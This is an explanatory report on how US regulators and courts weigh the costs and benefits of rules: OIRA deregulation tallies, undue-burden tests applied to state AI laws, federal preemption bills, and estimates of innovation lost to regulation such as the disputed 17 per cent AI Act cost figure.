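The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of the 646 actions concerned guidance, policy letters and internal papers, and that most of the other 218 removed rules for programmes that were already obsolete. The Treasury claimed $128.6 billion, or 61 per cent of the savings, partly by withdrawing tax guidance on laws that Congress had already repealed. Homeland Security's $47.7 billion included the end of a chemical security programme whose legal authority had expired in July 2023. These are errors in the baseline, because withdrawing old guidance saves nothing if nobody was spending money to follow it.

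Outsiders cannot check the savings for each action because OIRA has not published the worksheets. The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) instead added up the published rules with measurable effects in the calendar year and found net savings of $129.7 billion. All of the net savings came from two rules. One ended a Treasury requirement for companies to report their owners, saving $84.0 billion, and the other repealed minimum staffing levels for nursing homes, saving $55.1 billion. All the other rules together added $9.4 billion in costs.

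The Treasury rule is hard to reconcile with the Center's statement that none of the department's 118 actions was a rulemaking. Either OIRA left the rule out of its tally or the Center overlooked it. If the Center overlooked it, much of the Treasury's total came from lifting a duty that companies would have had to meet.

Neither count subtracts lost benefits. The $55.1 billion figure does not account for any benefit the staffing levels would have had for nursing home residents, or any help ownership records would have given money laundering investigators.

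There is better evidence that agencies have issued fewer new rules. The Center counted 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024. Presidents usually hurry to finish rules in their last year, so first years make a fairer comparison. There were 70 in Biden's first year, 54 in Obama's and 23 in the first year of Trump's first term.

The projected savings have since grown to $1.5 trillion, under a July plan covering 702 rules that Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours deregulation, observed that the White House had stopped emphasising the ten-for-one ratio. It also complained that the government's last report to Congress on the costs and benefits of federal rules was an incomplete draft for 2023. Without those reports, there is no official total of benefits to compare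 with the savings.

### What courts add

Reagan's and Clinton's orders both state that they create no right to sue, so a company cannot ask a judge to strike down a rule because OIRA misread Circular A-4. Judges can strike down a rule if the agency failed to consider costs when a statute required it to, or if they find the rule "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions.

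#### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, using the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a staged ban on almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if future deaths were discounted.

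In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The court held that the EPA had to start with the mildest restriction and show why it was inadequate before considering the next. The EPA had rejected milder measures such as warning labels, but had calculated costs and benefits only for a near-total ban and for no new rule.

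The judges wanted to see the steps in between because a reasonable average can hide an expensive part, as it did with the last six months of the chatbot logs. The whole ban cost between $2.2 million and $5.4 million for each death it prevented. But the judges calculated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives, or at least $30 million per life saved.

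A requirement to analyse every milder option is extremely demanding. There are many ways to restrict a chemical, and an opponent can always suggest another. Under such a test, a regulator who wanted chatbot logs kept for a year might have to explain why each shorter period would not be enough. Clinton's order also tells agencies to impose "the least burden on society", but that instruction cannot be enforced in court, so it has never had the same effect.

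The EPA did not ban another chemical under this provision until after Congress rewrote it in 2016, removing the phrase "least burdensome". The EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, but it must consider costs and benefits, as far as practicable, when it chooses the restrictions. In March 2024 it used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

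#### Power plants

The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to consider later when setting the limits. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of reducing mercury and other toxic pollutants that it could put a dollar value on were $4 million to $6 million a year. But the same equipment would remove fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease, and this raised the estimated total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

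In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good." The Court did not require the agency to assign a dollar value to every effect, and it left open whether the agency could count the benefits of reducing fine particles.

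Graham and Noe list later decisions that go further. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit struck down a rule on charter fishing boats because its slight benefits bore no rational relation to its costs in money and privacy. In 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down an FTC rule that had tripled the cost of notifying the government about mergers, partly because the agency had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relation to the costs. Graham and Noe expect such cases to become more common now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

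#### Click to cancel

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. The FTC Act requires the Commission to publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives for any rule amendment that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The Commission did not publish one because it had estimated a smaller effect.

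An administrative law judge then found that the effect would exceed $100 million unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help, even at the lowest rates. The Commission had estimated that about 106,000 businesses sold this kind of subscription, so an average cost of $943 each would put the total above $100 million. The Commission prepared a final analysis but did not go back to publish the preliminary one.

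In July 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the whole rule. The judges reasoned that without the missing analysis, the public had no chance to challenge the Commission's figures and suggest alternatives. They did not decide whether the rule would do more good than harm. Judges can easily enforce a clear numerical threshold, but an agency can lose years of work if it wrongly estimates that a rule falls below it. Since Order 14215, the FTC has had to send its drafts to OIRA, whose staff might notice a similar problem earlier.

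### Benefits that nobody has priced

Critics of cost-benefit review object chiefly that benefits officials can describe only in words tend to get less weight than costs stated in numbers. Companies can usually estimate what they will spend on equipment and staff. Benefits such as privacy, dignity or better health many years later are harder to quantify, and they often go to people who do not yet know they will need protection.

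The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its past estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence". GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported that the change appeared in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power-plant turbines.

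Under the new practice, the monetized benefits of the 2015 power plant rule would fall from at least $37 billion to at most $6 million. The rule's $9.6 billion cost would then appear to far exceed its benefits, even though its effects on air quality and health would be the same.

The EPA told Good Morning America that it would still consider lives saved and would resume assigning them a dollar value when it had enough confidence in its models. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Planet Detroit that a zero value for lives saved was "unprecedented". Uncertainty is a reason to publish a range, since even a wide one gives readers more information about the uncertainty than leaving the figure out. The EPA published a range in 2015, and even the bottom of it was nearly four times the cost.

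Judges may not do much about it. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, pointed out in comments published by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but no court has told the EPA exactly how. An agency that described the health effects in detail would probably satisfy *Michigan*, although a judge could still find it arbitrary to ignore figures the agency had relied on for years.

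Defenders such as Graham and Noe reply that cost-benefit analysis itself favours neither side. In the 1980s many people expected it to block environmental rules, but Shapiro recounts that the results began to support stricter rules as economists learned to measure health benefits better. The value of a statistical life helped make that possible by letting analysts assign a monetary value to preventing deaths instead of only describing the benefit in words. On this view, when an estimate is missing, researchers should work to produce one.

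That reply is convincing for air pollution, where researchers have decades of data on exposure and deaths, but less so for a new technology, where regulators may have to decide before the research is finished. The missing numbers do not always help the companies, however, because a rule can also prevent useful products, whose value is rarely estimated in dollars either.

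## Undue burden as a limit on state AI laws

OIRA reviews only federal rules, so a company that thinks a state AI law costs too much has to go to court or to Congress. The Constitution limits the burden a state may place on trade with other states and, separately, the burden it may place on speech. The White House wants Congress to add a third limit, on burdens on AI development and use. Lawyers use "undue burden" for all three, but each test compares the burden with something different, and a law can pass one test and fail another.

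### Cantaloupes and interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has not acted. They nearly always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. For laws that treat both alike but still burden interstate trade, courts use the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

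Bruce Church, a farming company, grew cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and trucked them loose to its packing shed in nearby Blythe, California. Arizona ordered the company to pack the fruit in Arizona, so that the boxes would identify the melons as Arizonan and improve the reputation of the state's growers. The company would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant that it did not need, for a crop worth about $700,000. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the company. It held that an even-handed state law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Judges may also consider whether the state could have achieved its aim with less effect on trade.

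The word "clearly" gives the state a margin for error, but the Court did not say how wide. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, accept that a law costing $2 for every $1 of local benefit might survive, and ask whether one costing $3 or $4 would. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, including some that state AI laws regulate.

### What the pork case left of *Pike*

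In 2018, California voters banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California eats about 13 per cent of the country's pork but produces very little, so farmers in other states would have to make most of the changes. Pork producers sued, estimating that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 per cent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case before trial, by five votes to four.

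The producers mainly argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. Their decision matters for AI because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California law about that model affects engineers wherever they work. A company can no longer defeat such a law simply by showing that it reaches the company's offices in Texas. Ramaswamy and Perault are right that the limits remain unsettled, since a state that directly regulated transactions taking place wholly elsewhere might still lose.

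The producers also argued that the law failed *Pike*, and on this the justices split four ways.

| Justices | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Could a judge weigh it against the law's benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in principle |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

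Five justices thought the alleged burden was substantial, and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. But only four held both views, and the producers needed a majority that did.

*Pike* therefore survives, but it is now harder to use. A challenger must show a burden on interstate trade, and higher costs for some sellers may not be enough. If a few pork producers leave the California market and others take their place, trade between the states continues. By the same reasoning, the $45,000 that the log-retention law costs a startup would not count as a burden on interstate commerce unless it also kept out-of-state chatbots from reaching customers.

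The other obstacle is the kind of benefit the state claims. Barrett thought judges had no way to compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objection to cruelty. She might view an AI law differently if the state defended it by the fraud or deaths it would prevent, because federal agencies routinely put money values on such benefits. A state that carefully quantified its law's benefits would then make it easier for a court to weigh the law, which would help or hurt the state depending on how good its figures were.

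### Laws that require companies to publish something

Many state AI laws require disclosure, such as a published safety plan or a summary of training data, and the First Amendment limits what a government can make a business say. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. It held that a state may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception. But it warned that "unjustified or unduly burdensome" requirements could violate the First Amendment by discouraging businesses from speaking.

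In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the state. California required unlicensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to state in their advertisements that they were not licensed medical facilities. The notice was 29 words long, and some centres had to print it in as many as 13 languages. Even a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed the whole notice. The state had no evidence that women were mistaking the centres for licensed clinics, and the Court ruled against it by five votes to four.

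The burden was undue because the notice would have drowned out the centre's own message; the cost of printing it hardly mattered. Under *Pike*, the same notice requirement would probably have been upheld easily, because a few extra lines on a local billboard have almost no effect on trade between states.

#### Florida's explanation duty

In *NetChoice v. Attorney General of Florida* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a Florida law that required large social media platforms to write to any user whose post they removed or restricted. The platform had seven days to send a "thorough rationale" and explain how it had found the post. Users could sue for up to $100,000 in damages per claim.

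The judges pointed out that YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021. At one minute each, explaining those removals would take 16.7 million hours, the work of about 33,000 full-time staff for the quarter. But that count was worldwide, and the law protected only Florida residents. If Floridians had written 1 per cent of the removed comments, the work would take about 330 people, and software could draft most of the explanations.

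The possible damages are harder to reduce. A platform that sent ten million letters a quarter and wrote one inadequate explanation in every 100,000 would face up to 100 claims each quarter, worth as much as $10 million. Nobody could be sure in advance which explanations a Florida court would find "thorough". A cautious platform might leave offensive posts up to avoid the risk, and this effect on its editorial choices was the main reason the judges found the duty unduly burdensome. They let Florida enforce most of the law's other disclosure duties, including one to publish the platform's moderation rules, which a company needs to write only once.

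Four months later, the Fifth Circuit upheld a similar duty in Texas. It reasoned that only burdens on speech count under *Zauderer*, not the general difficulty of making a disclosure, and it was not persuaded that the Texas law would lead platforms to say less. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), mainly because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. It told the lower courts to examine whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression". Neither ruling is binding now, but courts will face the same disagreement about which burdens count when companies challenge AI disclosure laws.

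#### California's training-data law

California requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to train their systems. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that the summary would reveal trade secrets and force the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge in *xAI v. Bonta* refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its secrets mostly in abstract terms and did not accept that consumers would learn nothing useful from the summaries.

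The ruling was preliminary, and xAI could still win with better evidence. Its argument has failed so far for the same reason that vague objections fail in discovery. A judge cannot tell whether a summary is unduly burdensome until the company shows which detail would help a competitor and why it could not write the summary without that detail.

### Order 14365 and the missing list

In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. A president cannot override a state law by executive order, so the agencies had to work indirectly. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, including on interstate commerce grounds, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also led to the FTC's July 2026 statement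 on AI accuracy.

The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of the state laws it considered onerous. The list would have been the first official application of a word like "onerous" to real AI laws, and it could have shown which costs the department counted and whether it considered benefits. Some automated news sites reported that the department had published the list, but law firms following the order later reported that it had not. A month after the deadline, Ramaswamy and Perault also described the department's assessment as still to come.

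In April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. xAI argued partly on interstate commerce grounds. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side but argued only that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. An equal protection claim is about whether a state treats people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex, so the government did not have to show that the law's costs exceeded its benefits. Equal protection was probably also the easier argument to win after the pork case.

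Colorado has since revised the law, so a court has much less reason to weigh the original version. As a result, the case that seemed most likely to show how *Pike* applies to AI may not do so.

### A burden on AI itself

Under the March 2026 framework, companies would no longer have to show that a state law impeded interstate trade or interfered with speech, only that it placed an undue burden on AI. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* explains that a state law could slow the adoption of AI without affecting interstate commerce. Suppose a state required a nurse to check every chatbot answer before a hospital passed it to a patient. The rule would apply equally to local and out-of-state chatbots, and it would probably survive *Pike*. But a judge could easily call it an undue burden on AI use because it would remove most of the savings from using a chatbot.

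Just Security's main objection is that the White House framework mentions only the burden a state law imposes. Under *Pike*, a judge also has to consider what the state gains from the law. A judge applying the framework might strike down an expensive law without considering what it was for.

A court could read "undue burden" to exclude a law's benefits, but it need not. "Undue" means more than is warranted, and it is hard to decide how much burden a law warrants without looking at its purpose. In discovery, judges compare an undue burden with the likely benefit of the evidence. In disability law, however, the list of factors leaves out the benefit to the worker, and judges had to add it. A court reading an AI statute could follow either example.

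The Supreme Court also disagreed over whether to weigh burdens against benefits in abortion cases. For thirty years it struck down state laws that placed an "undue burden" on a woman's access to abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the majority weighed a law's burdens against its medical benefits. Four years later, in *June Medical Services v. Russo*, Chief Justice John Roberts cast the deciding vote but rejected that weighing, asking only whether the law placed a substantial obstacle in women's way. Lower courts then disagreed about which approach to follow until the Court abandoned the test in 2022. Congress could prevent a similar dispute over AI by adding a phrase such as "in relation to the law's benefits to residents of the state".

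The table sets out the three tests as they now stand.

| | Interstate commerce (*Pike*) | Speech (*Zauderer*) | AI (the March framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on | Trade between states | What a business says or chooses to publish | Developing and using AI |
| Comparator | Benefits within the state | The state's reason for requiring the disclosure | Not stated |
| When the law fails | The burden is clearly excessive | The disclosure is unjustified or unduly burdensome | The burden is "undue" |
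| Who has the burden of proof | The challenger | The state | Not stated |

#### The protected categories

The framework recognises some state interests by category. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when a third party used a model to break the law. The framework also opposes undue burdens on using AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

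Just Security gives two examples of what the last provision could cover. A shop may lawfully set its own prices, but when competing shops feed private data into the same pricing software, the software can coordinate their prices faster than the shops could by meeting. Giving emotional support is also lawful, but a chatbot that imitates a therapist can make users dependent on it. In both cases, the state has a reason to regulate the AI version that does not apply to the ordinary activity.

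The term "generally applicable" is also unclear. Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. The underlying ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the audit requirement applies only to software. The framework does not specify whether a judge should consider the ban or the audit requirement when deciding if such a law is generally applicable.

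Relying heavily on general laws is also risky because they may not cover harm from AI. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and therefore not covered by product liability law, and that they owe no duty of care under negligence law. If those arguments succeed, a state limited to its general laws might have none that apply. But the developers may lose, and then general laws would cover more harm than Just Security expects.

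### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption mostly point to the number of different state laws. Ramaswamy and Perault count more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and over 1,500 in the first months of 2026. Most bills fail, however. Just Security reports that 38 states have adopted nearly 100 measures. If those were all adopted in 2025, about one in ten of that year's bills became law.

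ARI (2025), a report on the proposal to suspend state AI laws, describes the expected gains: startups would avoid high compliance costs, businesses and consumers would face less legal uncertainty, and American companies would be freer to compete abroad. Companies face costs in finding out what each state requires, even where the requirements turn out to be similar, and a large company can spread the legal fees over far more customers. Ramaswamy and Perault, who want courts to weigh these costs more carefully, argue that differing state laws make it harder for startups to compete against "deep-pocketed platforms".

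In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on a Senate frontier AI proposal, Londono (2026) called the patchwork of state technology laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The White House's allies in Congress make the same case. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who published a draft AI bill in March, wants "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

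The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether companies can comply with all of them at once. Suppose one state requires the chatbot startup to keep its logs for six months, which would add $15,000 to its costs, and another requires twelve months, which would add $45,000. The startup could comply with both laws by keeping every log for twelve months, so the six-month law would add nothing to the $45,000. But if a third state banned keeping conversations for longer than nine months, the startup would have to separate its users by state, which might cost more than the storage.

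The state laws on frontier AI mostly resemble the six-month and twelve-month laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the other two states allow 72 hours. A developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 24 hours when there is such a risk and within 72 hours otherwise. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues, so startups would gain little from displacing these particular laws.

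The argument for uniformity is stronger where states set different definitions, file formats or design requirements for ordinary AI products. *Pike* balancing is poorly suited to this problem because a court reviews one state's law at a time, and laws that each cost little can be expensive together. Congress can consider their combined effect, which is a good reason for Congress to decide, whatever standard it chooses.

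### Giving judges better evidence

Ramaswamy and Perault do not ask Congress to replace *Pike*. They think judges get the answer wrong because the parties rarely bring systematic data, with the result that bad laws survive and good ones may fail. Their main proposal is that every state AI bill should come with an evidence statement containing:

- an estimate of the burden, including compliance costs and effects on prices and product quality;
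- evidence of the benefit, including how common the harm is now and how much the law would reduce it;
- an account of the cheaper alternatives that legislators considered and why they rejected them.

The state would then review the law every six to twelve months to see whether the estimates were accurate. Companies could report their costs to the Commerce Department anonymously. The attorney general of the state that passed the law would describe its benefits to the court, and attorneys general from other states would describe its costs to their residents.

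Ramaswamy and Perault would also have OIRA analyse the costs and benefits of proposed and enacted state laws. The Attorney General or the Commerce Secretary would choose the laws, and OIRA would publish its analyses for judges to use. OIRA can in practice veto draft federal rules. It would have no such power over state laws, but a judge with no other figures might give its analysis a great deal of weight.

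California had no evidence of confusion to offer in the pregnancy centre case. A statement prepared in advance might have exposed that gap before the law passed, or filled it. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that better records would make some laws harder to strike down. They also warn that the statements should not become an obstacle to passing laws, which they easily could in a legislature with few staff.

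OIRA's role is harder to defend as proposed. Under Order 14365, the Justice Department is already challenging state laws in court, and the Commerce Department is responsible for identifying the onerous ones. If those officials also chose which laws OIRA examined, they could leave out every law whose benefits plainly exceeded its costs, and judges would see an unrepresentative selection even if each report were accurate. OIRA also works for the same president as the lawyers on one side of the case. Letting states request reviews of their own laws would correct some of this, as would publishing the worksheets, which OIRA has not done for its deregulation totals.

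Nobody could question an anonymous company about its cost estimate, and companies that dislike a law would have the most reason to submit one. In the ChatGPT discovery dispute, by contrast, the publishers could question OpenAI's witness under oath about why searching its logs was difficult. Anonymous reports might help identify expensive provisions, but a judge would need evidence from named companies before relying on the amounts.

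### Bills that avoid the adjective

In June 2025, the Senate debated a ten-year moratorium that would have preempted state AI laws. Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had announced a compromise that would have cut the period to five years. States could also have kept laws on matters such as child safety and artists' voices, as long as these did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee had banned unauthorised AI imitations of singers. Under the compromise, singers relying on that ban might first have had to defend it against a claim that it burdened AI too heavily.

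Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and within days the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Senators had many reasons to oppose the moratorium, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of the wording. By June 2026, Blackburn was working on a new package with the White House. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), her office insisted that the package was not "blanket pre-emption" of state laws on AI or child safety.

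The House bills limit preemption by subject and time. The June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not those on using released systems. The Future of Privacy Forum found that this would leave it unclear whether many laws were preempted, because a rule about how companies offer a chatbot may also require them to train or test it differently before release. Trahan's office said that the draft would displace California's training-data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Industry groups, civil society groups and labour unions raised objections to the draft.

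After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their general laws, laws protecting minors, and power to regulate the companies that use AI systems.

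| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not regulate | The development of AI models | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, related audits and incident reporting |
| How long the limit would last | Three years | No end date |
| California's training-data law | Displaced, according to Trahan's office | Apparently untouched, since it does not concern catastrophic risk |

The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a Trahan press release that Capitol Releases reproduced.

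The July bill would not require a judge to weigh competing interests, but some cases would still be difficult. The duty to keep chatbot logs would probably survive, since storing records is not one of the three subjects. A duty to report every failure of a safety filter to the state might not survive, because the bill's definition of incident reporting includes a "material failure of a safety mitigation" without requiring any risk of catastrophe, and the limit protects every company that builds or trains a model, however small. The heading of that definition refers to "frontier AI", so a state could argue for a narrower reading. Lawyers could also argue that "new" means only duties that states impose after the federal law passes, though that reading would spare the laws that Trahan's office named.

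The July bill would also give states federal safety rules in exchange. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and pass outside audits, and state attorneys general could help enforce these duties. Just Security complained that the March framework would impose duties on developers only for child safety, leaving a gap wherever it displaced a state law.

The sponsors put their balancing test in the federal safety standard. Outside assessors with access to a developer's records would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to "outweigh" the risk, considering the probability and size of both. Courts would not have to weigh a state law's burdens to decide whether the law survived.

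In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said it addresses catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a private draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The draft would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws.

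The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so the scope of that override was unclear. If it covered only state laws on the same catastrophic risks, it would resemble the July House bill. If it covered all state AI laws, it would displace rules on hiring, lending and chatbots without replacing them with federal rules.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House bill, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to two committees on 23 July and had no later action as of September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

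## What evidence of foregone innovation counts

Foregone innovation means the products, firms or improvements that would have existed without a rule. People lose out when a useful product never reaches them, so anyone weighing a rule should count that loss. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so every estimate compares the actual world with an assumed baseline, and two honest analysts can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different baselines.

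Berkeley's withdrawn lectures were an unusual case because anyone could count the recordings before the university took them down. Even there, the university had other reasons for removing them. A product that a company never started leaves much less evidence.

### Separating it from other losses

Suppose the chatbot startup from the log-retention example plans to add a feature that helps users talk through a crisis. The feature would flag many more conversations, so the startup would have to store many more logs. The law could affect it in four ways.

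| Effect | What happens | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | The startup pays $45,000 a year for storage | The startup, and its customers if prices rise |
| Delay | It launches the feature six months late | Users, for six months |
| Transfer | Some customers move to a larger rival | The startup, but the rival gains |
| Foregone innovation | It drops the feature, and nobody else offers one like it | Users who would have benefited |

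Adding these effects together can count the same loss twice. If the startup drops the feature, it never pays to store the extra logs. If a rival serves the same customers, the startup's lost profit is mostly a transfer to the rival, although the customers still lose if the rival's version is worse or more expensive.

A paper from the Cato Institute similarly distinguishes short-run from long-run costs. The short-run opportunity cost of an AI rule is the cost of administering it plus the output lost, and the long-run cost is the projects that never appear. The paper cites projections from Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 per cent. Those projections cover all of AI, whereas the cost of a particular rule is only the part of the gain that it prevents. The projections don't show whether that part is a thousandth of the gain or half of it.

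### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, by how well each shows that a rule caused a loss.

| Evidence | Source of the baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' statements and surveys | What firms say they would have done | Firms may exaggerate, and firms that never started cannot answer |
| Compliance-cost models | Assumptions about what firms already do | They measure spending, not missing products |
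| Before-and-after comparisons | The trend before the rule | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Studies with a comparison group | Similar firms or places outside the rule | The two groups may differ, or the rule may affect both |

Economists sometimes also estimate the monetary value of what consumers lost. Such an estimate is only as reliable as the count of missing products it uses, so it can rest on any of the four.

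### Firms' statements and surveys

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, seventeen months after the EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law. One developer in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and decided not to launch it.

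The survey answers are fairly good evidence because they concern decisions the developers had already made. Developers who had left the business could not take part, so the survey may understate the effect. But nobody knows whether the unlaunched apps would have attracted any users.

Predictions are weaker evidence. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported on a survey about the EU's AI Act, conducted among 113 European start-ups and seven venture capital funds while legislators were still debating the law. Only 65 per cent of the start-ups had known about it beforehand, so about 40 were judging the effects of a law they had just heard of. Counts of state AI bills, such as the one Crenshaw gave for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, are weaker still, because they do not show that any product was abandoned.

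A company's own statement is much stronger if it names the product, includes the internal documents in which the company decided to stop developing it, and shows what the rule would have cost. Judges in discovery disputes already expect this sort of detail from a party that claims an undue burden. The company should also say whether a competitor launched something similar, since customers may then have lost little.

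### The 17 per cent figure

People debating the AI Act often repeat that it will add 17 per cent to the cost of AI. The figure comes from a study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission published the study in April 2021 with its proposal for the Act.

The researchers used a €170,000 AI system as their reference. They estimated that a company would spend about €29,000, or 17 per cent of the system's cost, to meet the proposed requirements, such as those on training data, documentation and human oversight.

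The result depends on two assumptions. The requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school, and the researchers assumed that these made up 10 per cent of all AI systems. They also calculated the 17 per cent figure for a company that had done none of the required work. Most developers already test their systems for accuracy, for example, so the Act would add less than the full cost of testing.

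Both limits soon disappeared from public discussion. The headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described the figure as a share of "total AI investment costs". Mueller then announced a much larger total in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology.

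In September 2021, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* called the €31 billion estimate grossly exaggerated. Its researchers thought Mueller had probably multiplied 17 per cent by the highest forecast of total European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. If so, €31 billion implies total investment of about €182 billion. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions, including the Commission's expectation that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk.

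| Share of AI investment that the requirements cover | Requirements that companies already meet | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | €31 billion |
| 15% | None | €4.6 billion |
| 10% | None | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | None | €1.5 billion |
| 10% | Half | €1.5 billion |

Mueller defended the work in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He argued that his figures included the cost of a quality management system, a set of procedures that the Act requires of companies selling high-risk AI, and that the rest of the dispute was about how many AI systems would be high-risk. Commission staff replied that they had left out this cost because most companies making AI already had such a system.

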